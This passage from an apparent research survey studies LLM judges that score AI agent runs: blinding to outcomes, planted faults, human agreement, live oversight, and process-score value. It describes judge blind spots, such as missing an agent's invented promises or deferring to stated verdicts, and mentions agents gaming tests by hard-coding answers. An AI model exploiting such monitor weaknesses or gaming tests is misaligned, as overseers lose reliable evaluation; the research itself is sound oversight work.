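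A second experiment used 60 disputes between the user and another person. Both models tended to side with the user. When GPT-4.1 was told not to, it became biased against the user instead. When it was given the verdict of a copy that had not been told which party was the user, it followed 83% of the verdicts that favored the user and 76% of those that did not. A blind judge's score should therefore be used directly, not passed through a model that has seen the outcome and can overrule the score.

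Neither experiment involved outcomes, and both models had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Unlike race or gender, an outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision. Still, Nakayashiki's instruction to judge decisions by what was known beforehand also reduced, but did not eliminate, the effect of chance failures on newer models' lessons.

Brown and colleagues tested whether an instruction could make judges of agent runs less likely to defer to a stated verdict. The judges could run code and inspect the files or databases that the agent had changed, and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached a verdict, which they set to the opposite of the judge's verdict without the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reversed 18% of its correct verdicts. This fell to 5% when the researchers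 added a line warning that stated verdicts might be unreliable and telling the judge to reach its own conclusion. They consider the 5% figure optimistic because they wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less likely to correct its mistakes. When its original judgment was wrong and the note pointed to the right answer, the judge corrected itself in 30% of cases without the instruction but only 12% with it. About a third of the helpful corrections across the study came from better investigation, such as running a check the judge had previously skipped. Brown and colleagues conclude that designers should teach judges to weigh earlier verdicts against the evidence rather than blind judges to them.

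That argument is stronger for their task than for process scores. Their judges had to determine whether the agent succeeded, which a reliable verdict directly establishes. A judge that rates how the agent worked benefits from the verdict only if it leads the judge to a flaw it had missed. A designer could get some of that benefit by recording a blind score first and then asking a judge that has seen the outcome to point to specific faults in the record. Instructions are still useful for clues that cannot be removed, such as the output of the agent's own tests.

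### Judges that receive the answer by default

Many evaluations show judges information that blinding would remove. Yan and colleagues describe showing judges the test verdict or the reference solution as a default in deployed evaluation software. In MCP-Bench, the prompt that asks the judge to score planning also contains the agent's final solution and a summary of the run. The judge also receives a more precise task description and an analysis of tool dependencies, neither of which the agent saw. It may therefore mark down a plan for missing something the agent could not have known.

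Wang and colleagues run the judge five times, with the rubric in a different order each time, and average the scores. This reduces the influence of the order, but all five prompts contain the final solution, so averaging cannot remove the solution's influence on the planning score. The judge needs the solution to score task completion, but the planning score could come from a separate call that leaves it out.

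## Which faults judges find in the steps

A blind score is useful only if the judge can find faults in the steps that remain. Some researchers test this by planting faults in correct runs, and others pay people to label real agents' runs.

### A support desk with planted faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and confirm eligibility. Then it must either refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate the case, and send a reply that promises only what the tool outputs support. The refund tool does not enforce any of these steps and will pay out even if the agent never checked the order's eligibility.

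In the main experiment, a fixed script played the agent and followed the procedure correctly. A second program then changed one action in the script and reran it, so the tool outputs in the faulty runs were real. This produced 400 runs, 100 of them clean and 50 with each of six faults. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, judged every run twice. The first prompt contained only the customer's request and the final reply, and the model judged whether the reply resolved the request. The second prompt added every step and an instruction to check each one.

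| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: discrimination | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
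| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 76% | 0.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The "flagged" columns give recall, the share of faulty runs that the judge flagged. The discrimination columns give what Mohammadi calls paired discrimination, the same measure as in Ghafouri's table. Each faulty run is paired with the clean run it came from, and the measure equals (a − b)/n, where n is the number of pairs, a is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and b is the number in which it flagged only the clean one. A judge that flags every run has a recall of 100% and a discrimination of 0.

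The first row shows why recall alone is misleading. The reply-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs with a repeated lookup, but it also flagged the 17 clean runs they came from, because the replies were identical. Its flags are therefore not evidence that it detected the repeated lookups. It flagged these runs despite an instruction in its prompt not to suspect a failure just because it couldn't see the steps.

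Recall reached 76% on other faults because of the kinds of run in which those faults could occur. The reply-only judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 clean runs that escalated a case because the order was too old, was non-refundable or belonged to someone else. An agent can only refund the wrong amount when a case calls for a refund, so that fault always appeared in runs the judge tended to flag anyway. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four reply-unchanged faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination was still zero.

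The problem remains when harmful faults are separated from harmless ones. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the runs in which the fault led to the wrong refund or escalation, and 45% of those in which the result was still right. Subtracting the flag rates on the matching clean runs reduces these figures to 39 and 5 percentage points.

Ghafouri found that judges that saw the tool calls but not the tool outputs caught all 12 of the clinical errors with the highest potential for harm, but also flagged many correct runs. Judges that also saw the outputs raised far fewer false alarms but missed 3% to 8% of those errors, depending on the instructions and whether they saw the agent's reasoning.

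### What the step-checking judge caught and missed

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

Fixed rules did nearly as well on the four faults that left the reply unchanged. A program with eight rules always caught three of them and missed only the repeated lookup. Mohammadi later added a ninth rule requiring the exact order of steps, which caught the repeated lookup too. But when a real agent worked at the same desk, the ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated twice or without checking eligibility. A judge may be more useful than rules when there are several acceptable ways to do the work, though the scripted runs could not test that.

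A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the same step-checking prompt and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, with a recall of 99%. In 222 of its 297 correct flags, it also named the faulty step, so its choice of step seems to reflect information about the runs that its verdicts did not. One model and one prompt are not enough to show whether size was the cause, though judge size also affects how useful process scores are.

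The 14B judge's most worrying failure was missing invented promises. Each of these runs followed the procedure and then added one of four false sentences to the reply. The judge caught the one about a 10-euro voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. One reply included "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool output mentioned a subscription. The judge found all six steps correct and reported a clean run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its 41 explanations for missed promises, the judge mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the compute and did not help, because all three verdicts were wrong in most of the missed cases.

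An outcome-blind judge that never sees the closing message would avoid this problem, but it could not catch a false promise in that message, so someone would have to check the message separately.

### The view and the instruction

The two versions of the 14B judge differed both in the input they received and in what they had to check. Mohammadi therefore ran all four combinations of input and checking task, after publishing predictions.

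| What the judge saw | What it had to check | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | The reply | 0.00 | 0.46 | 23% |
| Request and reply | Each step | −0.01 | 0.49 | 16% |
| Request, reply and all steps | The reply | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Request, reply and all steps | Each step | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0% |

When the judge could not see the steps, no instruction enabled it to detect faults that left the reply unchanged. Even with the steps, it missed some of these faults when asked only about the reply. It caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups, which did not harm the customer. A judge assessing the result apparently overlooks faults that don't affect it.

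The instruction mattered much less in Ghafouri's study. When judges saw the full record, their discrimination on errors that left the answer unchanged was 0.80 with an overall assessment, 0.81 with a check of each step and 0.83 with a safety checklist. The difference may be small because the overall assessment asked whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely, which is a broader question than whether the reply was good.

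Neither study measures what a judge gains from not seeing the outcome. Mohammadi's step-checking judge saw the final reply in every run, and all of Ghafouri's views include the final answer. Their results show that a judge needs the steps, not that it does better without the outcome. The reply may even have helped Mohammadi's judge. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunded the full price but the reply stated the smaller, authorized amount, a contradiction that a judge could notice. This cannot explain the whole result, because the judge also caught all 25 unchecked refunds in which the amounts matched.

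Seeing the agent's reply may have made the judge less accurate on real runs. Mohammadi used Qwen2.5-14B as the agent in 60 cases, and the rule checker found that it had stopped too early in 13. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, though it caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that read as if the issue were resolved. That reply may have led the judge to miss the early stop, in which case hiding it would have helped, but nobody tested this. The judge was also assessing runs by its own model, and 13 cases is a very small sample.

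### Agreement with people on real runs

Real agents' mistakes are messier than those created by a program that changes one action at a time. Pisupati and colleagues collected runs from two open models on customer-service and data-science tasks, and had judges check each step for errors without seeing anything after it. Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the judges' 1,131 flags. They accepted 555 completely, accepted the location but not the explanation for 289, and rejected 287.

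| Judge | Flags | Location and explanation right | Only the location right | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The paper reports about 88% agreement on location and 65% on reasoning for its strongest judge. These figures are somewhat higher than the percentages above, which were calculated from the paper's pooled counts. In both sets of figures, a blind judge usually pointed to a real problem but often misunderstood what was wrong. Such misunderstandings would matter if a developer used the judge's written critiques to correct the agent.

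More reasoning cut the same model's share of rejected flags from 41% to 16%. Qwen3 looks slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, but it raised far fewer flags, and reviewers fully accepted 148 of them, compared with 250 of GPT-OSS-120B's. The reviewers didn't search for errors that all the judges had missed, so the data show how often flags were right but not what share of the errors the judges found. The data also lack the clean counterparts needed to calculate paired discrimination.

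Unlike the judges, the reviewers could read the rest of each run, so some of the flags they rejected may have been fair given what the judges could see.

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label every step instead of only the flagged ones. In each of the benchmark's 305 tasks, an agent operates a Linux desktop by mouse and keyboard, for example to build a spreadsheet and then a presentation that uses its chart. The tasks break down into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For each step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Some tasks took a person 5 to 20 hours to label.

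The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort. To measure agreement, the team used macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, so a judge can't score well by always answering yes.

| Question about the step | Judge against human labels | Second person against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
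| Does it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was almost as reliable as a person at recognizing that a subgoal was complete, and completing a subgoal is itself a small outcome. It was much worse at deciding whether a step helped, which is closer to what a process score has to measure. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because feasibility and progress are more subjective. Subjectivity can only be part of the explanation, since two people working independently still agreed closely on both.

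The judge was also too optimistic. People labeled the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of steps, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. With reasoning switched off, the judge's figure rose to 9.7%, so reasoning made it less likely to label a subgoal infeasible. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tested 20 models on human-labeled steps of tool-using agents, also found that judges could lean toward positive labels and had trouble recognizing steps that neither helped nor hurt. Such a judge would give an agent too much credit for unproductive steps. In one *OSWorld-Pro* run, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

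The *OSWorld-Pro* judge read the whole run in one request, including up to hundreds of screenshots, but was not given a final verdict. It could therefore see later steps when it rated earlier ones. The team had first tried rating steps separately but stopped because it took too many requests or too long, and the paper does not compare the scores from the two methods. Its figures are for a judge that can see what happened next. A judge limited to the steps so far might do worse on feasibility, which often becomes clear only later.

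### Diagnosing a known failure and supervising a live run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares the two situations more directly and without human labels. Its agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. A model examines a run and proposes a replacement for one action. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that action, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue from there five times. It also replays the agent's own action five times from the same point, because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates.

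In one run, the agent had paid a customer's refunds but sent an inadequate email about them. Several models replaced the email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with its original email, for a score of 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of the last refund, one step earlier. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five with the original refund, for a score of −60 points.

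Models reviewed runs under two conditions. In the "autopsy", they read a complete run and knew that it had failed, but not why. In live oversight, they saw only the run so far, and only before irreversible actions such as refunds and emails. They could step in once, and did not know whether the run would fail. Canale and Soulis mixed 25 runs heading for success with the 62 heading for failure. Four models reviewed the same 62 failures under both conditions.

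| Model | Score in autopsy | Score in live oversight | Stepped in on failing runs | Stepped in on succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse live, by 14.5 points. The other three differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the margins of error are around 10 points, so a moderate advantage from knowing the outcome could have gone unnoticed. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 47.4 in the autopsy when allowed to reason longer, but nobody tested it live at that setting.

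All four supervisor models stepped in on nearly every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone, without knowing how any of them would end. This is encouraging for blind judges. However, the successful runs were not clean versions of the failed ones, and 18 of the 25 came from an agent that produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could in theory have recognized that agent's style and trusted it. Canale and Soulis checked for this and found that supervisors instead raised false alarms more often on that agent's successes than on those of the weaker agents.

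GPT-6.1 Sol had trouble with when and how to step in. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of theirs. GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to act early. In 40% of the failing runs, it stepped in before the point it had named in its own autopsy, which left the agent plenty of time to make the same mistake anyway.

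The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from knowing that the run failed, because in the autopsy the model also saw every later step and could choose any point in the run. The choice of points probably mattered little, since 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's valid autopsy answers named a step where it could also have acted live, and those answers scored 48.2 on average. Separating the effect of knowing about the failure from the effect of seeing later steps would require a version in which the model reads the complete run without being told that it failed. Proposing a repair also requires more of a model than scoring the process, since a judge can recognize a bad step without knowing what the agent should have done instead.

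## Whether an outcome-blind score adds to what the outcome and cost already show

An evaluator who asks a judge to score finished runs usually already knows whether each run passed the visible check and how much it cost. A process score that only repeats this information is useless to that evaluator, even if it tracks the quality of the work. Psychologists similarly ask whether a new aptitude test has incremental validity, meaning that it improves predictions beyond what existing measures allow. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan and colleagues applied this standard to process scores for agents, and also compared a blind judge with the same judge after it was given the outcome.

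They define the incremental value of a score S as

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

T is the result of the visible check, C is the cost, and E is a later consequence that the evaluator cares about but cannot yet observe. The function m measures how well a statistical model predicts E from the items after the bar. The main measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random run with the good consequence above a random run without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* explains that gains in AUC tend to look small when the existing measures already predict well. A gain of a few hundredths can therefore still matter.

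### A check that needs the hidden fix

The agents had to write regression tests, which are short programs that fail while a bug is present and pass once it is fixed. The 158 tasks came from seven Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, an agent received the bug report and the buggy code, and had 14 actions to read files, search, run draft tests and submit a test. Three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (4B, 8B and 14B) produced 1,255 runs.

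Software then ran each submitted test once on the buggy code to produce the visible verdict. The test failed in 722 runs, as it should at that stage. It passed in 186 runs and could not run in 232, and the agent had submitted nothing in 115.

A test can fail on buggy code without detecting the bug. Django's date-field bug is an example, though Django was not among the seven projects. A good test would submit an enormous year and fail because the form crashes. A test that misspells the field's name would also fail, but it would keep failing after the bug was fixed. Reliably telling the two tests apart requires running them on the fixed code, which the agents never saw.

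Yan and colleagues therefore ran each test three more times, twice with the real fix and once with an unrelated change to the same project. A test had the good consequence if it passed both times with the fix and still failed with the unrelated change. They call this consequence sealed because neither the agent nor the blind judge has the material needed to compute it. Of the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, 213 passed the first run with the fix, all of them passed the second, and 208 also failed with the unrelated change.

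The judge read the run and the submitted test and rated five qualities from 1 to 5: grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery. The process score was the average of the five ratings. In the main condition, the judge saw the run without the verdict. Of the other three conditions, one added the real fix, one added the verdict, and one replaced every tool output with a placeholder. A regression model then combined the scores with the verdict and cost. To check whether its predictions held for new code, the team trained it on six projects and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until each project had been the test case.

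### Which judges added something

| Judge | AUC of the blind score alone | Gain over verdict and cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 (−0.011 to +0.050) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 (−0.014 to +0.060) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 (−0.006 to +0.065) |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | +0.018 (−0.012 to +0.057) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | +0.050 (+0.013 to +0.095) |

The verdict and cost alone predicted the sealed consequence with an AUC of 0.826, and adding the 32B judge's score raised this to 0.876. Only the 32B judge's gain had an interval that excluded zero. On the same runs, its gain was 0.027 to 0.036 larger than those of the other four judges, and each difference was clearly above zero. Letting the 14B judge reason before scoring made it a better judge on its own but did not increase what its score added to the verdict and cost.

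The smaller judges may still have added a little. Their estimated gains were all just below 0.024, the smallest gain the same analysis could reliably detect when the team tested it with artificial scores of known strength.

A second family of judges showed a similar jump, with Gemma-3-27B adding 0.049 and the 12B and 4B versions adding 0.003 and 0.002. Total parameter count cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, added just 0.010. All of the judges were open models that the team could run on its own hardware. Today's leading models are far stronger, and the study did not measure how much more they would add.

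The gain also depended heavily on which agent's runs the judge scored. The 32B judge added 0.110 (0.039 to 0.183) on the 4B agent's runs, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on the 8B and 14B agents' runs, with intervals that included zero. The verdict and cost predicted the consequence much less well for the 4B agent (0.652) than for the other two (0.862 and 0.836), so the score had more room to improve the prediction. The same pattern appeared among the 722 tests that failed on the buggy code, which all have the same verdict. For these tests, cost alone gave an AUC of 0.644, and adding the score raised it to 0.746. The good consequence occurred for 42.0% of the tests with an above-median score and 17.2% of the rest.

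It is less certain that the judge was rating the process. Specificity, the most predictive of the five ratings with an AUC of 0.753 on its own, is largely a property of the finished test, which the judge could read. Recovery, the only rating that does not overlap with the definition of the sealed consequence, had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing. This may be weak evidence about recovery itself, because the average rating was 1.26 out of 5, so the judge hardly distinguished between runs. But scoring rubrics from other papers gave a similar result. The MCP-Bench rubric added 0.053 over verdict and cost, whereas TRACE, which rates efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity, added nothing.

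The sealed consequence is also an outcome, though a more demanding one than the visible verdict. The study has no independent rating of how soundly the agents worked.

### Counting actions instead of judging them

A judge costs money for every run it reads, while a short program can count an agent's actions almost for free. Yan and colleagues tried eight such measures: the numbers of file reads, searches, test runs, directory listings, malformed actions and distinct files read, the length of the submitted test, and whether the agent had ever run its own test. Adding these to the model shrank the 32B judge's gain from 0.050 to 0.020 (−0.001 to +0.048). Yan and colleagues conclude that most of what the judge adds can be recovered from these measures.

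The paper's own figures do not support that conclusion.

| What the model uses | AUC without the judge's score | AUC with the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Verdict, cost and the eight counts | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Adding the counts raised the 0.826 by only 0.001. If they contained most of the judge's information, it should have risen most of the way to 0.876. The judge's gain shrank because the model that included its score got worse when the counts were added, perhaps because patterns in the counts from six projects did not hold in the seventh. On these data, an evaluator would have done best using the judge's score without the counts.

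Simple measures have done better against judges in other tests. Advani compared the two on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, where agents write no closing message that could mislead a judge. GPT-4o's best AUC was 0.537, even with a checklist of what to look for. A detector trained on labeled runs reached 0.953 on tasks it had not trained on, but unlike the judge, it had the advantage of learning from known outcomes. An evaluator with a few hundred labeled runs could train a simple program the same way.

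*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested another judge by asking it whether runs had succeeded. The judge labeled 97% of them failures, including all 64 successes, and its AUC of 0.483 was no better than guessing. Using the probability the model assigned to "failure" instead of its written answer gave an AUC of 0.433, so the problem was not just a badly placed threshold. This was one judge with one prompt, but the smaller judge in Mohammadi's study also flagged almost every run.

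### What the judge gains from the verdict

The 32B judge scored all 1,255 runs under each of the four conditions.

| What the judge received | AUC of the score alone | Change from blind (95% interval) | Gain over verdict and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run, without the verdict | 0.728 | – | +0.050 |
| The run and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) | +0.052 |
| The run without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) | +0.036 |
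| The run and the verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) | +0.056 |

Learning the verdict made a large difference. Seeing the fix made little, although Yan and colleagues had expected it to be the more dangerous leak because a judge that has the fix can check the test against it. They describe the 0.103 as inflation, which is accurate when someone reports an informed judge's AUC as a measure of insight into the process.

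But the increase is not evidence of outcome bias. All 208 good tests were among the 722 that failed on the buggy code. A judge that learns that a test passed there, or could not run, can correctly conclude that the test is not good. Simply ranking those 722 runs above the other 533 gives an AUC of 0.755 with no judge at all. (The study's own model got only 0.668 from the verdict, probably because training it on different projects each time put its predictions on slightly different scales.)

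An evaluator who has the verdict can also add it after the judge has finished. When the researchers combined the blind score with the verdict in their regression model, the AUC was 0.820, close to the informed judge's 0.831. The published counts suggest that a simpler rule would also work. Ranking the 722 failing tests first, with those that have above-median blind scores at the top, gives an AUC of about 0.83. When cost was also included, the blind and informed scores gave almost the same accuracy, 0.876 and 0.882.

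Blinding therefore did almost no harm to this evaluator's predictions, but it didn't improve them either. The results give no sign that seeing the verdict distorted the judge's reading of the work, but the study always gave the true verdict, and a test for distortion would need false ones as well.

The blind judge also often had strong hints of the verdict, because the agents could run draft tests on the buggy code and read the full output, which is nearly the same check that produced the verdict. If an agent submitted the last draft it had run, the judge could usually work out the verdict from the record. The 0.103 is therefore the effect of stating the verdict outright, on top of those hints.

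Replacing the tool outputs with placeholders removed many of those hints but left the agent's own comments. This did not clearly hurt the 32B judge, though the interval includes losses of up to 0.070. The 14B judge got worse by 0.047 (0.005 to 0.089). Ghafouri's judges lost far more, but they had to check clinical values against the record.

### When the visible result is unreliable

Another experiment favored blinding more clearly. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Nine models each wrote ten candidate programs for each of 212 problems, and the system had to pick one. One component wrote and ran tests, and a separate 4B judge assessed whether each program was correct. The judge either saw the test results before deciding or decided blind, in which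 case a formula then combined its verdict with the results.

| How the system picked a program | Correct picks, VerilogEval-v2 | Correct picks, ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 57.98% | 62.50% |
| Blind judge only | 62.77% | 63.10% |
| Judge that saw the test results | 60.61% | 63.69% |
| Blind judge and tests, combined afterwards | 65.10% | 68.25% |

Judging blind and adding the test results afterwards beat showing the judge the results by 4.49 and 4.56 percentage points, and was ahead for all nine models on both benchmarks. On VerilogEval-v2, the judge that saw the results did worse than the blind judge's score alone. Yang and colleagues read the explanations from the judge that saw the results and found that it tended to approve programs that passed every test, including some with errors the tests did not cover. It also marked programs down when the test was wrong.

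The Verilog judge saw many misleading test results, because the tests rejected about half of the correct programs. In the regression-test study, by contrast, the visible verdict was always right about which tests could not be good. This difference may be why seeing the result helped the regression-test judge and hurt the Verilog judge. The Verilog judge may also have done worse because it had trained only on examples without test results, so a prompt containing them was unfamiliar. It read finished programs rather than trajectories, so its results are evidence about blinding in general and not about process scores.

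Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for judging blind. Let Y be whether a program is correct, E the test results, R the judge's blind verdict and R′ the verdict after the judge has revised it in light of E. Then

I(Y; E, R′) ≤ I(Y; E, R)

where I is the amount of information that the items after the semicolon give about Y. Since R′ is made from R and E, an evaluator who keeps those two separately has at least as much information as one who keeps E and the revision. In the extreme case, a judge that just copies the test results contributes nothing beyond them.

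The inequality applies only if the judge revises a judgment it has already formed. It does not cover a judge that rereads the code after seeing a failed test and finds an error it would otherwise have missed. Some of the judges that Brown and colleagues studied improved in this way. The inequality also does not give a good way to combine E and R.

### Sorting all runs and choosing between runs of one task

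*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor can achieve a high AUC computed over many tasks by identifying which tasks are hard, even if it can't distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task.

The regression-test study is vulnerable to this problem because two of its seven projects supplied 91% of the good tests. Agents wrote 132 good tests for sympy and 58 for xarray, but only one for sphinx, in 295 runs. A judge that gave low ratings to everything written for sphinx would appear accurate. When the team instead split the data by task, so that the model could train on other tasks from the same project, the 32B judge's gain fell from 0.050 to 0.031 (0.002 to 0.060).

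The researchers found 46 pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task with the same visible verdict, in which only one run had produced a good test. The judge scored the run with the good test higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9, and the same in 11. So the blind score contains some information about individual runs beyond the agent, task and visible verdict, though 46 pairs is a small sample.

That information helped little in picking the best of several runs. Across 473 groups of runs, the score improved the choice by only 0.006. Many groups probably had no good test to pick, because only one run in six produced one. Using the score to decide whether an agent should try again also gained almost nothing.

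The score was more useful for triage, meaning deciding which runs to trust or examine more closely. If an evaluator discarded half of all runs using only the verdict and cost, 93.3% of the good tests would remain. Adding the blind score would raise that to 97.1%, or about eight more of the 208 good tests. The score also helped before there was a verdict. After only the first four of an agent's 14 actions, it raised AUC by 0.061 over simple measures of the same four actions.

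Other judges have been better at choosing between runs. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 attempt each Terminal-Bench 2 task five times and let a judge without access to the hidden tests pick one attempt. This raised the share of tasks solved from 83.1% to 86.5%, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge chose among three attempts per task, each by a different model, and the share rose from 76.1% to 78.2%. That is 1.4 points higher than the best of the three models, which solved 76.8% on its own.

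Part of the difference may come from how the judges expressed their scores. Kwok and colleagues found that a judge giving whole-number scores tied in about 27% of pairs, similar to the 11 ties in 46 above. They avoided ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. These finer scores can still rank a pair wrongly. In 100 repeated comparisons of one correct and one incorrect database query, a judge with a five-point scale scored the correct one higher 12 times and tied 88 times. With averaging and a 20-point scale, it scored the correct one higher 77 times and the incorrect one higher 23 times.

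### Choosing runs to train on

Yan and colleagues used their scores only to evaluate finished runs, not to train agents. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether process scores can pick better training examples. From a public collection of coding-agent runs, they kept only those that had passed their tests, so the outcome could not distinguish between them. They then selected sets of 1,024 in different ways from the 38,382 that were short enough to use, and trained the same 30B model to imitate each set.

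| How the team chose the 1,024 runs | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.4% |
| At random | 24.8% |
| Shortest runs | 24.2% |
| Lowest structural scores | 21.8% |
| Highest structural scores | 27.6% |
| Highest ratings from a GPT-4o judge | 28.4% |

The structural score uses no language model. It combines seven measures computed from the log, including whether the agent narrows down the files it is working on, whether its actions match its stated intentions, and whether it keeps repeating commands that fail. Li and colleagues estimate that rating the eligible runs with GPT-4o would cost about $2,750, while computing structural scores for all 258,134 runs in the collection would cost well under a dollar.

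The judge's lead of 0.8 points is four of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The team trained each model only once, so that gap could easily be chance, and even the 14 extra tasks that the structural score gained over random selection are modest evidence. A separate check makes the structural score more credible. Software-engineering students compared pairs of successful runs on the same task without seeing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring run in 78.7% of pairs, excluding those where the verdict changed with the order of presentation.

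These results suggest that a process score can be useful for training even when every run has the same outcome, and that producing the score may not require a judge. The model was trained to imitate a fixed set of runs that another model had produced before anyone scored them, so it could not exploit the scores, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning could.

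## How well judges predict which plans will succeed

A judge that scores a plan before anyone carries it out can't see the outcome, so nothing needs to be redacted. Once an agent has carried out the plan, an evaluator can compare the score with the result. Researchers have used this test mostly in machine learning, where agents can propose experiments much faster than they can run them.

The test measures forecasting, so a judge could do well on it and still reward the wrong plans. A sound plan can have a low chance of success. The plan for the Django bug was reasonable but failed an arbitrary hidden test. A judge that accounts for how often hidden tests reject correct fixes should lower its forecast for such a plan without lowering its rating of the plan's quality. A plan that will probably fail can also be the right choice. An experiment with a 10% chance of gaining 5 points gains 0.5 points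 on average, while a safe change with a 90% chance of gaining 0.2 points gains 0.18. Conversely, a plan to hard-code a test's expected answers is likely to pass but is not sound work.

### Plan quality and the odds of success

Oota and colleagues compared ratings of plan quality with later success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Two models planned 134 tasks in five ways, and a judge that saw only the goal, the tools and the plan rated each plan from 0 to 3. Two rounds of the experiment produced 20 correlations between rating and success, ranging from −0.06 to 0.18, and 11 were negative. Only the largest would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and about one in 20 would be expected to pass by chance alone.

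The judge's ratings may have correlated weakly with success because the judge, a 26B model, rated plans too highly. Its average rating was above 2.4 in nine of the ten combinations of model and planning method, which left little variation to compare with success. The tenth combination had an average of 1.94 and the highest correlations. The agents' departures from their plans cannot be the main reason, because the correlations were just as weak when software made the agent follow a fixed plan.

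Models can also forecast poorly when asked directly for the odds. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models read a coding task and the existing code, without running or changing anything, and estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. On 100 tasks, the AUC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. The estimates were also far too high. Gemini's averaged 99%, but its agent solved 22% of the tasks.

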